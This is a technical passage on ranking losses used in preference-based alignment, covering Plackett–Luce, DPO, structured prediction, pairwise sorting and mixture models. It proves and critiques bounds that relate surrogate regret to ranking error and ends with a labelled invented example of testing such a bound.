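A short proof shows where the assumptions enter. For one list, let p be the judges' probabilities of choosing each response and S the softmax of the model's scores. If the scores can take any values, the lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of p, so the surrogate regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to S. Now suppose response i is the most likely winner but the model picks j. Then S_j is at least S_i, and

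$$p_i - p_j \;\le\; (p_i - S_i) + (S_j - p_j) \;\le\; \sum_k |p_k - S_k| \;\le\; \sqrt{2t}.$$

The last step is Pinsker's inequality, a standard limit on how far apart two distributions can be when their divergence is small.

The same steps apply to top-k classification, which counts an error only when the judge's winner is missing from the model's k highest-scoring responses. The top-k error defined earlier is stricter because it requires the first k responses to be in the right order. Replacing i and j with two sets of k responses gives √(2t) again, for every k. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2024) study top-k classification in *Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification*. This target suits a system that passes a shortlist to a user or a second judge.

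The theorem assumes that H is complete, so that each score can be any real number, and symmetric, so that the model can choose the scores of different labels independently. Together, these conditions let the model give a list any set of scores. They apply to one list at a time, because the minimizability gap accounts for conflicts between prompts. A model that scores responses by length alone is complete but not symmetric. If three responses have 100, 200 and 300 words, it can give any one of them any score, but it can never rank the 200-word response strictly first.

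DPO's scores are not literally complete, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so a score cannot exceed β log(1/π_ref). But cross-entropy depends only on score differences, and these can take any value if the policy can be any distribution. Lowering all the scores by the same amount preserves their differences and can bring the total probability of the listed responses below 1, with the remainder going to other responses. A language model therefore meets the requirement if its logits are unbounded and it can adjust the probability of each listed response separately. A network with bounded weights doesn't meet it, and a short fine-tuning run probably doesn't either.

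This matters more for lists than for pairs. With two responses, any fixed score range above zero still allows a bound that shrinks to zero with t, but with three or more it does not. Suppose the scores of four responses can differ by at most 1, and judges choose them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05. The loss is lowest when the first two responses are tied at the top of the range and the other two are at the bottom. The softmax then gives each of the first two a probability of only 0.366, which is less than the judges do, so lowering either score raises the loss. Scores very close to this tie can rank the second response first, with a regret of 0.1 and almost no surrogate regret.

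For a score range of B, the top-1 regret in such cases can reach

$$\frac{K-2}{2e^{B}+K-2}.$$

With B = 3, this error is 0.05 for four responses and 0.26 for sixteen. Keeping it at 0.01 requires a range of 4.6 for four responses and 6.5 for sixteen, so the required range grows only with the logarithm of K, whereas the bound on permutation error needed a range that grew as K log K. Zhong extends the cross-entropy theory to bounded score sets, and for K ≥ 3 any such bound must allow for this error.

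Mao and colleagues also analyse the mean absolute error loss, which is 1 minus the softmax probability of the winner. Its bound is linear, Γ(t) = Kt, because the predicted response always has a softmax probability of at least 1/K. When that response is the wrong one, the loss's regret is therefore at least 1/K of the target regret. The linear rate did not help in their experiments. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, this loss reached 9.0% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for cross-entropy. They attribute the difference to the factor K and to the difficulty of optimising the loss.

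Some datasets mark each response as good or bad. For such data, Mao and colleagues extend classification guarantees to ranking in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*. RankBoost applies an exponential loss to pairs of one good and one bad response, while AdaBoost applies it to single responses. The regret on RankBoost's loss is at most the regret on AdaBoost's loss times the model's classification error. They prove a similar result for the logistic loss and show that none is possible for the hinge loss. One score per response is enough in this setting, but good/bad labels do not determine a full order of the responses.

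### Treating each order as a label

Structured prediction is classification in which each label has parts, such as the grammatical tags of all the words in a sentence, and some mistakes are worse than others. Ranking fits this description because each label is one of K! orders, and the loss between two orders can be the permutation error or the share of pairs on which they disagree. The model scores each whole order separately and predicts the one with the highest score.

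The winner bound applies directly to permutation error, with each of the K! possible orders as a label. The surrogate is the negative log-likelihood of the observed order, and the regret is at most √(2t).

The log-likelihood is the wrong loss for minimizing reversed pairs. Suppose 35% of judges rank C, B, A, 33% rank A, B, C and 32% rank A, C, B. Training on it gives the highest score to the most common order, C, B, A, which reverses an average of 1.63 pairs per judge, compared with 1.03 for A, C, B.

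Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Structured Prediction with Stronger Consistency Guarantees*, show that the losses behind several standard methods, including structured support vector machines and max-margin Markov networks, are not Bayes-consistent. They propose new losses that credit every order for its similarity to the observed one. If ℓ(τ, τ_obs) is the share of pairs on which order τ disagrees with the observed order, their structured logistic loss is

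$$L = -\sum_{\tau} \big(1-\ell(\tau,\tau_{\text{obs}})\big)\,\log S(\tau),$$

where S(τ) is the softmax probability of τ among all K! orders. For symmetric and complete classes, the bound has Γ(t) = 2√t.

Γ does not contain K because the scale of the loss already depends on K. Averaged over all K! orders, an order agrees with the observed one on half the pairs, so the weights in the sum add up to K!/2, which is 12 for four responses and 20,160 for eight. If the loss is divided by this total, the bound for four responses becomes 6.9√t, where t is the regret in the rescaled loss. A regret of 0.001 then still allows an excess of 22% in reversed pairs.

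The larger obstacle is the assumption that the scores of whole orders can vary freely. Four scored responses provide three independent score differences, but 24 orders need 23. The Plackett–Luce model computes all 24 probabilities from the three differences, so most of the probabilities are tied to one another. With three responses, for example, it always satisfies

$$\frac{P(BAC)}{P(BCA)} = \frac{P(ABC)}{P(ACB)}\cdot\frac{P(CAB)}{P(CBA)}.$$

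Judges need not follow this rule. For the five annotators who split three to two between A, B, C and B, C, A, choosing a score freely for each order can bring the log-likelihood loss down to 0.673, while the best Plackett–Luce loss is 1.544. Applying the theorem to scored responses requires adding the difference of 0.871 to t. Even after perfect training, the limit on permutation regret is then √(2 × 0.871) = 1.32, which is uninformative because the regret cannot exceed 1.

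A network that takes all K responses in a given order and scores that order as a whole would meet the assumption. However, it would need up to K! evaluations per list, and it would score rankings instead of generating responses as a policy does.

Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019), in *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, reduce the number of outputs. They write the loss between a predicted order z and an observed order y as

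$$L(z,y) = \langle \psi(z), \varphi(y)\rangle + c.$$

The expected loss of any prediction then depends on the judges only through the average of φ(y). Training estimates that average with a smooth loss, and a separate decoding step picks the order with the lowest estimated loss. When the loss counts reversed pairs, φ(y) records which response won each pair, so four responses need six numbers instead of the 23 needed to describe a full distribution over orders.

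Decoding also corrects the ranking from the log-likelihood. In the example with three groups of judges, the fitted probabilities are correct, and choosing the order with the fewest expected reversals gives A, C, B. Nowak-Vila and colleagues derive quadratic lower bounds on the surrogate regret, which correspond to square-root rates. Their bounds cover conditional random fields, which train on the likelihood. However, this approach still needs six numbers, and three score differences cannot supply them.

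### Can a smooth loss have a linear rate?

The square root makes all these guarantees weak when training is nearly complete. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, design smooth losses that avoid it. Their one-sided logistic version is

$$\Phi(u) = \begin{cases} 1 + 2\log 2 - u, & u \le 1,\\ 2\log(1+e^{1-u}), & u > 1. \end{cases}$$

The loss is a straight line until the preferred response leads by 1, then flattens like the logistic loss, with a continuous slope at the join. Ordinary smooth losses have a square-root rate because they curve at a tie, where this loss is straight.

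For two responses and a complete class, the target regret is at most the surrogate regret t. A surrogate regret of 0.02 therefore limits the target regret to 0.02, compared with 0.2 for the logistic loss. This surrogate loss also has a built-in margin, with an optimal score lead of 1.08 when 51% of judges prefer a response and 1.69 when 60% do. However, the scores no longer equal the log-odds of the preference, and near-identical pairs still violate completeness.

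Mohri and Zhong state the same linear bound for structured prediction and for classification with many labels, where the loss is the sum of Φ over the differences between the observed label's score and each other label's score. Both theorems fail with three labels. In one counterexample, the labels have probabilities of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20 and scores of 2.0986, 2.0986 and 0, with the second score very slightly higher than the first. The target regret is 0.02, so the bound requires the loss at the tie to be at least 0.02 above the lowest attainable loss. The difference is only 0.0042, with the lowest loss at scores of about 2.27, 1.93 and 0.

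The error is in the first step of the proof, which assumes that one set of scores can give every pair of labels its best lead. Here the best lead of the first label over the second is 1.10, and that of the second over the third is 2.06. Scores with both leads would put the first label 3.16 ahead of the third, but the best lead for that pair is 2.13. A larger constant would not repair the theorem. If the probabilities are 0.4 + ε, 0.4 − ε and 0.2, the target regret is 2ε but the surrogate regret shrinks roughly as 42ε², so the target regret again scales as the square root of the surrogate regret. The structured theorem includes this case, because its loss reduces to the many-label loss when the target is zero-one error.

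The structured loss would take a lot of computation for rankings anyway, because it sums over ordered pairs of rankings. There are 552 such pairs for four responses and 1.6 billion for eight. Mohri and Zhong sample pairs instead. In a word-tagging test with an artificially enlarged set of 4,000 tags, their method reached 83% accuracy 17 times faster than an exact conditional random field. They prove that the variance of the sampled gradient does not depend on the number of outputs, but the proof treats the gradient as an average over outputs. The consistency theorem is about the sum, and the noise in an estimate of the sum grows with the number of terms.

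*Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020) gives another method with a linear relation between the two regrets. The method would still need a separate output for each pair's result if it were applied to reversed pairs.

### Learning pairs, then sorting

The third way is to train a model that takes the prompt and two responses and predicts which response a judge would prefer. *Learning to Order Things* (2011) calls this a preference function, with values between 0 and 1. PairRM, the judge in *Mind the Gap*, is a model of this general kind. Because the model takes both responses as input, its predictions can favor A over B, B over C and C over A, so a second step has to turn them into a ranking.

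For short lists, that step can be the exact search suggested earlier for pairwise disagreement. Let p be the true preference probabilities and q the fitted ones, and choose the order with the fewest expected reversals under q. An error in q affects the comparison between this order and the truly best one only on pairs that the two orders rank differently, and there it counts at most twice. The regret, measured as a share of pairs, is therefore at most twice the average of |p − q|. If t is the average excess logistic loss per pair, Pinsker's inequality gives

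$$\text{regret in reversed pairs} \;\le\; \sqrt{2t}.$$

This holds for any K, however the judges disagree. If the pair model comes from a restricted class, t also includes the excess loss of the best model in that class, which remains to be controlled. The pair model supplies K(K−1)/2 probabilities per list, which is the number of outputs a convex loss for this target needs, according to the earlier count based on Ramaswamy and Agarwal's method.

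The search becomes impractical for long lists, but it is manageable for sixteen responses, which have 65,536 subsets. The best order of any set consists of some last response and the best order of the others, so a program can work out the best order of each subset from the best orders of smaller ones.

For longer lists, *An efficient reduction of ranking to classification* (Ailon and Mohri, 2007) replaces the search with a procedure that remains practical for thousands of items. Randomised quicksort, for example, picks a random response as the pivot, uses the pair model to determine which responses beat it, and repeats this for the responses on each side.

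The sort's expected number of reversed pairs is at most twice the pair model's number of errors. The sort contradicts the pair model only when a pivot separates two responses and the pair model's answers on the three form a cycle. A judge's ranking has no cycles, so the pair model must be wrong on at least one of the three pairs. Each of the three responses is equally likely to be the pivot, and the sort then reverses the model's answer on the other two. For each mistake the pair model made, at most two of these three possible reversals can be new mistakes.

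This guarantee limits the error itself, so it is weaker when judges disagree. If 20% of judges are in the minority on every pair, a perfect pair model has an error of 20%, and the quicksort bound is 40%. The advantage of quicksort is that it needs fewer model calls.

| List length | One score per response | Quicksort, on average | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 16.9 | 28 |
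| 16 | 16 | 50.9 | 120 |

The quicksort figures assume preferences without cycles. For four responses, quicksort saves about one call, so exact search is the better choice. Collecting human labels is separate work, which *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) reduces by adaptively choosing which pairs to label.

### From the sorted list back to DPO

A pair model can rank responses but cannot write them, and it does not supply a score for each individual response, which DPO needs. Developers could still use it to relabel the data by replacing the judges' rankings of each list with the single order that the search finds. They would then train with DPO on all the pairs in that order.

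A bound for the two steps together follows from the triangle inequality for reversed pairs. The share of pairs on which the policy disagrees with a judge is at most its disagreement with the new order plus the new order's disagreement with the judge. Every pair that the policy reverses has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so

$$\text{regret in reversed pairs} \;\le\; \sqrt{2t} + \frac{L_{\text{new}}}{\log 2},$$

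where L_new is the policy's average logistic loss per pair on the relabelled data. If t is 0.005 and L_new is 0.02, the policy reverses at most 13 percentage points more pairs than the best order does. The bound has no factor that grows with K.

For the five annotators, the search returns the ranking A, B, C, and DPO then trains on labels that no longer conflict. This avoids the result in the counterexample, where using one score per response led to the ranking B, A, C.

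However, relabelling discards the information that two annotators in five rank A last, and DPO will keep widening A's lead over B for as long as training lasts. Developers who prefer the Borda order would not want this result.

The second term also contains a loss instead of a regret, so it goes to zero only if the policy can fit the new labels. A pair that the policy cannot separate has a loss of about log 2 and counts as a full error. When there are majority cycles, the best order of two responses may depend on the rest of the list, so the same pair can get opposite labels in different lists, and no set of scores fits both.

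## Bounds under the Plackett–Luce model and weaker assumptions

Treating each order as a label bounds permutation regret by √(2t), but only if the model can score all 24 orders of four responses separately. The same bound holds for a model with one score per response if the judges' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. Weaker assumptions about the judges still guarantee the right order in the limit, and they also give a rate for the logistic loss over all pairs.

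### A bound from the entropy of the rankings

For one list of responses, let P(τ) be the share of judges who give the order τ, and let Q(τ) be the Plackett–Luce probability of τ under the model's scores. The average Plackett–Luce loss has two parts:

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log Q(\tau) \;=\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \;+\; \sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}.$$

The loss is the entropy of the rankings plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q. The entropy measures how much the judges disagree, and no model can reduce it. By Pinsker's inequality, the differences |P(τ) − Q(τ)| add up to at most the square root of twice the amount by which the loss exceeds the entropy.

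The argument also relies on the earlier point that the sorted order is the most probable one under Q. *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) includes a short proof. In any other order, some response with weight a = e^h is directly above one with a larger weight b. If r is the total weight of the responses below them, swapping the two multiplies the order's probability by (b + r)/(a + r), which is more than 1. Repeating such swaps eventually produces the sorted order.

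The rest follows the proof of the top-1 bound, with whole orders in place of single responses. If τ* is the judges' most common order and τ_h the model's, then Q(τ_h) is at least Q(τ*), so the permutation regret P(τ*) − P(τ_h) is at most the sum of |P(τ) − Q(τ)| over all orders. Averaging over prompts and using the concavity of the square root gives

$$R(h)-\mathbb{E}[C^*]\;\le\;\sqrt{2t},\qquad t=R_{\text{PL}}(h)-\mathbb{E}[\text{entropy}],$$

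where C* is the lowest permutation error that any order can reach on a list. The inequality holds for every distribution of rankings and every score function. If t is 0.005, the model's order is wrong at most 10 percentage points more often than the best order.

Suppose the judges follow the Plackett–Luce model and H contains their true scores. Those scores reduce the loss to the entropy, so t is the ordinary surrogate regret and both minimizability gaps are zero. For this family of distributions, the inequality is an H-consistency bound with Γ(t) = √(2t). It applies to neural networks with bounded weights, and at K = 2 it is the familiar pairwise bound.

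This does not contradict the negative theorem for near-identical responses, which relies on judges who are unanimous about a pair that no function in H can separate. If H contains the true scores and they differ by at most 0.01, the judges split no more unevenly than 50.25 to 49.75, and misranking the pair raises the expected ranking error by only 0.005. Mohri and Zhong's hard-margin theorem allows any judges and restricts H instead.

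The same bound holds for the share of reversed pairs, top-1 error and 1 − NDCG (with complete rankings and fixed gains). The sorted order minimizes the expected value of all three under Q, and each loss is at most 1. Replacing P with Q therefore changes the difference in expected loss between two orders by at most the same sum.

The bound depends on the list length K only through t, which grows with K because the divergence adds up over the stages of the ranking. If each stage contributes 0.01, the bound is 0.24 for four responses and 0.55 for sixteen. The largest possible permutation regret shrinks as lists grow. With true scores spaced 1 apart, the best order has a probability of 0.31 for four responses and 0.05 for eight. The regret can't exceed that probability, so the bound is informative only when t is below 0.049 for four responses and 0.0013 for eight.

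Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound here because it counts differences on all K! orders, while the regret involves only two. Merging the other orders into one outcome gives the tighter bound √(2st) for each list, where s is the share of judges who give either τ* or τ_h. This raises the threshold for eight responses about tenfold, to 0.013.

### When the judges do not follow the model

In general, t is the surrogate regret plus a misspecification term, which is the amount by which the best loss in H exceeds the average entropy. Training reduces only the surrogate regret. For the five annotators, the misspecification term is the difference of 0.871 found earlier, so the limit is 1.32, which excludes no possible value of the regret. A sharper inequality than Pinsker's would not help, because under this argument the regret can still be 1 once t reaches log 2, or 0.693.

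The bound is still useful when the misfit is smaller. In the Mallows model, the probability of an order falls by a fixed factor for each pair it reverses from a central order. With three responses, a factor of one half and the central order A, B, C, the central order has a probability of 0.381, and the two next most likely orders have 0.190 each. No Plackett–Luce model matches these probabilities, but the closest has a divergence of only 0.011. After perfect training, the bound on regret is 0.146. Every wrong order has a regret of at least 0.190, so the bound guarantees the right order. The guarantee still holds if training leaves up to 0.007 of surrogate regret.

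### Order-preserving judges

Xia and colleagues proved a guarantee for ListMLE, the Plackett–Luce loss, that holds even if the judges do not follow the Plackett–Luce model. A distribution over rankings is order-preserving for response i over response j if swapping the two in any ranking that places i above j makes the ranking less probable. If this holds for each neighbouring pair in some ranking of the K responses, that ranking is the most probable one, and minimising the Plackett–Luce loss over unrestricted scores finds it.

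The proof supposes that the model scores i below j. Swapping their scores would then lower the loss on every order with i above j and raise it by the same amount on the matching order with i and j swapped. The order with i above j is the more probable of the two, so the average loss would fall, and the original scores could not have been optimal. The theorem also covers the cosine loss of RankCosine and a version of ListNet that compares whole distributions over orders.

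Plackett–Luce distributions with distinct scores and the Mallows model satisfy the condition, but the five annotators' rankings do not. Of the annotators, 60% give the order A, B, C and none give B, A, C, as the condition requires for A over B. But none give A, C, B and 40% give B, C, A, so the condition fails for A over B. It also fails for B over A, because of the first comparison.

Taken literally, the condition excludes even unanimous annotators. If everyone ranks A, B, C, then A, C, B and B, C, A both have probability zero, so neither is strictly more probable. *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* relaxes the condition, requiring only that each order with A ahead of B be at least as probable as the same order with A and B swapped, and strictly more probable in at least one case. The paper proves that, under this rank-differentiable condition,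 the usual pairwise losses are consistent for weighted pairwise disagreement, although they can fail under the low-noise condition when judgments are incomplete.

The theorem needs one correction, because its definition allows ties in the shared ranking but the proof ignores tied pairs. Suppose 48% of judges rank B, A, C, 25% rank A, B, C, 24% rank A, C, B and 3% rank B, C, A. This distribution meets the definition with A and B tied above C. Since 51% of judges prefer B to A, the ranking B, A, C reverses the fewest pairs. But A beats 1.46 responses on average and B beats 1.27, so the logistic loss over all pairs puts A first. Requiring the condition for every pair, with no ties, fixes the problem.

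With that correction, the logistic loss over all pairs also has an explicit rate. Let w_i again be the Borda count of response i. If i belongs above j, each exchange of the two changes the gap between their places by at least one in either direction. The difference w_i − w_j is therefore at least the majority's lead, the share preferring i minus the share preferring j. When the summed loss is t above its minimum, the fitted averages ŵ lie within √(Kt/2) of w, as the earlier NDCG argument showed. Adding up the leads on the reversed pairs and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

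$$\text{regret in the share of reversed pairs}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2(K+1)}{3(K-1)}\,t}.$$

This bound is √(2t) at K = 2 and 1.05√t at K = 4, so with four responses an excess loss of 0.01 limits the regret to 10.5 percentage points. Here t is the excess over the lowest loss that any scores can reach, so a restricted class of scores again adds a misspecification term.

It is hard to establish whether real judges meet these conditions. For four responses, the order-preserving condition involves 36 comparisons of probabilities per prompt, 12 for each neighbouring pair. One ranking per prompt is not enough data to test any of these comparisons.

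### Guarantees for the top of the list

If only the first k places matter, the judges have to meet a weaker condition. *Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking* adds up the probabilities of all orders with the same first k responses and applies the order-preserving condition to the totals. The first k + 1 responses must form a chain of pairs that meet this condition, but each later response only has to fall below some response ranked kth or lower. For k = 1, the condition on a pair requires only that one response come first more often than the other. The five annotators meet it, since the three responses come first 60%, 40% and 0% of the time. The proofs are in a technical report by Xia, Liu and Li, *Top-k Consistency of Learning to Rank Methods*.

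However, the loss has to meet more requirements as k falls. It must not depend on how judges order the responses outside the top k, but the full Plackett–Luce loss does. Suppose 40% of judges rank A, B, C, 30% rank B, A, C and 30% rank C, B, A. A is the most likely winner, but Plackett–Luce training puts B first because nobody ranks B last. The paper states this counterexample for any split in which the first group is the largest and the other two are equal. That is too broad for the Plackett–Luce loss, since training puts A first when the split is 90%, 5% and 5%.

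Stopping the likelihood after k stages corrects the loss, and it greatly improved results on some search data. On the TD2003 benchmark, NDCG at rank 1 was 0.24 with the full loss, 0.40 with k = 1 and 0.50 with k = 10. On OHSUMED, the values were 0.548, 0.529 and 0.558. TD2003 has only two relevance grades, so a full ranking made from them is mostly arbitrary, which may explain why the full likelihood did so badly there. The theory does not explain why k = 10 beat k = 1 at rank 1.

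Lan, Zhu and colleagues, in *Position-Aware ListMLE*, keep every stage but give earlier stages more weight. In their example, which has five documents of different grades, one model swaps the top two and another reverses the bottom three. The first model has the better Plackett–Luce loss (3.21 against 4.72), but the second has the better NDCG (0.985 against 0.871). With a large enough weight on the first stage, the loss ranks the two models in the same order as NDCG.

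They prove that the weighted loss is consistent for weighted pairwise disagreement under the rank-differentiable condition, and conclude that it is theoretically better than ListMLE. The conclusion doesn't follow, because when the condition holds for every pair, the same order is best for both targets and both losses find it. The weights matter when the condition fails. For the five annotators, the learned order changes from B, A, C to A, B, C once the second stage has less than 46% of the first stage's weight. This change removes the permutation regret here, but a loss that depends mostly on the winner can pick the wrong order on other data.

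### Full rankings or separate pairs

A consistency bound starts from the excess loss over the whole distribution, and a statistical bound is needed to show how many lists it takes to reduce that excess. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses rewards that are linear in d fixed features, with judges whose rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. It compares maximising the full likelihood with splitting each list of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

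Both methods converge at a rate of roughly √(d/n) for n lists. The proved error bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K² and a worse dependence on the reward range, but Zhu and colleagues attribute that factor to a loose proof. With enough data, the full likelihood is more accurate because it has the smaller variance.

The size of this advantage is easy to calculate when all responses have equal true scores. In that case, the table shows how many independent comparisons of random pairs from the same list carry as much information as one full ranking, and how many more lists the splitting method needs for the same precision.

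| List length | Pairs in the list | Equivalent independent comparisons | Extra lists needed after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 8 | 28 | 10.6 | 13% |
| 16 | 120 | 25.2 | 19% |

For lists of four, the efficiency gain is small, and it assumes that the Plackett–Luce model is correct. When the model is wrong, the two methods can converge to different orders, as they do for the earlier 68% majority.

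Under the Plackett–Luce model, the entropy bound limits ranking error for a given sample size. When the number of lists n is large, a maximum-likelihood fit of d parameters has an expected excess loss of about d/(2n), so the expected permutation regret is at most about √(d/n). UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts. With one list per prompt and 4,096 features, the bound is about 0.25. This bound applies only to fitting the final layer and assumes that the features are fixed and correct.

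Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that the guarantees of Zhu and colleagues and two later papers do not improve with longer rankings and can get worse. When a bound does improve with longer lists, the gain may come from the Plackett–Luce assumption. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives an extreme example in which a query contains several copies of response A and several of response B. A Plackett–Luce judge provides one independent comparison for each pair of copies, but a human judge is unlikely to reconsider the same two answers afresh each time.

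A good average ranking also does not ensure a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large the dataset. Some responses appear rarely in the data, so the fit can overestimate the reward of one of them and lead the policy to choose it. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the fitted reward prevents this failure. The ranking bounds do not rule it out, because they average over the distribution that supplied the lists.

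### Pooled judges and mixture models

Even if every judge follows a Plackett–Luce model, the population as a whole may not. Under the model, the odds between two remaining responses do not depend on which response was ranked first, but in a mixed population the first choice gives information about the judge's preferences and so changes those odds.

Suppose half the judges have scores of log 4, log 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have these scores reversed. The population splits evenly on every pair. But a judge who puts A first has an 80% chance of belonging to the first group, and such judges prefer B to C by three to two. The orders A, B, C and C, B, A each have a probability of 0.214, and the other four have 0.143. No Plackett–Luce model can have two separate peaks like these, because swapping neighbours into score order raises the probability until the whole list is sorted.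 The best fit puts B slightly ahead of A and C, giving an order with a regret of 0.071. The misspecification term is only 0.019, but the resulting bound of 0.19 exceeds the largest possible regret.

*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) connects this problem to survival analysis. The Plackett–Luce likelihood has the same form as the likelihood for Cox's proportional hazards model, which assumes that the ratio between two items' event rates never changes. Nagpal warns that differences within a population break this assumption on polarising topics, so the fitted model will probably misestimate preferences.

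A mixture model fits k Plackett–Luce models at once, each with its own scores and a share of the judges. This can restore the entropy bound, because the proof requires only that the predicted order be the most probable one under the fitted distribution. Two components can fit the five annotators almost perfectly, so t goes to zero and the most probable order is A, B, C. With four responses, finding the most probable order requires adding up the components' probabilities for each of the 24 orders.

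Recovering the groups is harder. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts an earlier result that different mixtures of k components can produce the same distribution when rankings have at most 2k − 1 responses. Lists of four responses are therefore too short to identify three groups. This doesn't affect the ranking bound, because mixtures with the same distribution also have the same most probable order. But developers who want a separate policy for each group need to know the true mixture.

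MoPLEx lengthens each list by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them, unranked, below the originals. Li and colleagues prove that longer lists can identify the groups, but their proof uses the probability that each generated response comes first. MoPLEx always places these responses last, so its training data contain no information about that probability.

On 3,612 UltraFeedback rankings, selected because the four grading criteria disagreed, the method nevertheless ordered 75.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 65.5% for a single Plackett–Luce model and 70.7% for a mixture without the generated responses. This accuracy is measured within each group, so it assumes that the right component has already been chosen. The groups were also grading criteria, which may be easier to separate than groups of people.

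Four components with four responses require sixteen model evaluations per prompt instead of four, and longer lists require more. Li and colleagues evaluate only a few responses exactly and estimate the other scores from gradients, which cuts running time and memory by up to a factor of three. The mixture likelihood is not convex, so training may stop at a poor local solution with a large t. A fitted mixture also consists of several policies, and its most probable order may not match the order given by any of them.

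## Testing a listwise guarantee on a trained model

A bound on ranking error can be correct without ruling out any level of error for a particular model. Developers can check for this by measuring the terms of the bound on held-out lists, which the model did not see in training.

### Measuring the terms

A testable claim specifies the target loss, the training loss, the hypothesis set H, and the distribution of prompts, responses and judges. It also specifies the score, which for DPO is the scaled log-ratio, not the probability. H needs the most care because the same description can fit different classes. "Llama-3-8B with rank-8 adapters" is one class if the adapter weights can be any size and another if training stops after 500 steps. A theorem that assumes unrestricted scores may cover only the first.

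Testing the bound does not require the best errors in H, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows the best function in the class. Surrogate regret plus its minimizability gap equals the average loss minus the average of the lowest losses that H can reach on each list, so the best-in-class error cancels. For the Plackett–Luce loss, the lowest loss on a list is at least the entropy of the judges' rankings. Subtracting the entropy instead can only make the right side of the bound too large, so the bound still holds. An entropy estimated from a few judges is too low on average, which errs in the same direction. Estimating the lowest losses by fitting the model to one list at a time is riskier, because the right side comes out too small if the optimiser stops short of the lowest loss.

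The margin-shifted list bound is simpler still. Both sides subtract the same average of the best conditional errors, so the whole inequality reduces to

$$R(h) \;\le\; \frac{R_\gamma(h)}{\log(1+e^\gamma)}.$$

To test the guarantee, developers need only the average shifted loss on held-out lists. If the quotient is 1 or more, the bound rules out no value of the permutation error. Developers have to compare a bound on regret with the largest regret any order can have, which may be well below 1 when judges disagree.

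Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, calculates how many held-out pairs such measurements need. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate an error rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and 4,612 are enough to estimate it to within 0.02. Pairs from the same list are not independent, so for a listwise test these sample sizes count lists. Estimating the loss takes more lists because its values can fall outside the range 0 to 1. If the loss could range from 0 to 10, the same inequality would require about 73,800 lists to estimate it to within 0.05. If its standard deviation is 1, the usual normal approximation requires about 1,540. Li notes that these sample sizes do not allow for wrong labels, test data that leaked into training, or repeated selection on the same benchmark.

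### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts with eight responses each. Five judges rank every list and always agree. The model's scores are evenly spaced over a range of 10. Its order matches the judges' on 600 lists and reverses the top two responses on the other 400. The developer evaluates the Plackett–Luce loss without a margin, first on the full lists and then on every set of three responses within each list.

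| Invented data | K = 8 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average Plackett–Luce loss | 2.33 | 0.26 |
| Limit on permutation error (loss / log 2) | 3.36 | 0.38 |
| Largest possible permutation error | 1 | 1 |
| Measured permutation error | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Limit on share of reversed pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Measured share of reversed pairs | 0.014 | 0.014 |

For eight responses, the bound on permutation error is uninformative. For three, it limits the error to 38%, while a random order would be wrong 83% of the time. The limit on reversed pairs uses the logistic loss summed over pairs. This limit is the same in both columns because every pair appears in equally many sets of three, and it is informative even for the full lists.

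Sampling error doesn't change the verdict, since the 95% interval extends only about 0.05 either side of 3.36. The entropy bound from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. The judges agree, so the entropy is zero, and √(2t) is 2.16 for eight responses and 0.73 for three.

Both limits are far above the measured errors, so anyone who has the held-out lists can estimate the error more accurately by counting mistakes. But the bound holds for every function in H, so developers can use it before training to work out how low the loss must fall. For permutation error without a margin, the loss per list must be below 0.693, whatever the list length.

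### Varying the lists and the score range

A fair comparison of list lengths holds the number of labels fixed, which requires deciding what counts as a label. A budget of 8,400 labels covers 2,800 lists of three whether each label is a pairwise comparison or a ranked response, but it covers only 300 lists of eight if labels are comparisons and 1,050 if they are responses. Training runs also need the same amount of computation, since longer training may explain part of the gain from longer lists. For evaluation, taking shorter lists out of longer ones, as in the example, keeps the prompts, responses and judges the same.

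Developers can vary the score range by changing the rank of the LoRA adapter. Mohri and Zhong used a rank of 8 in their comparison of losses but did not report other ranks. A fuller test would repeat the training at ranks such as 2, 8, 32 and 128 and record the range of scores within each list. Varying the rank alone is not enough, because the learning rate, the number of steps and β also change the range.

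The developer can run another check without retraining the model. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged, so the developer may use whichever constant gives the lowest limit, as long as they choose it using other lists. In the example, stretching the range from 10 to 20 lowers the limit for eight responses from 3.4 to 2.2. Stretching it to 30 raises the limit to 2.6 because each mistake is penalized more heavily, and no rescaling makes the bound informative.

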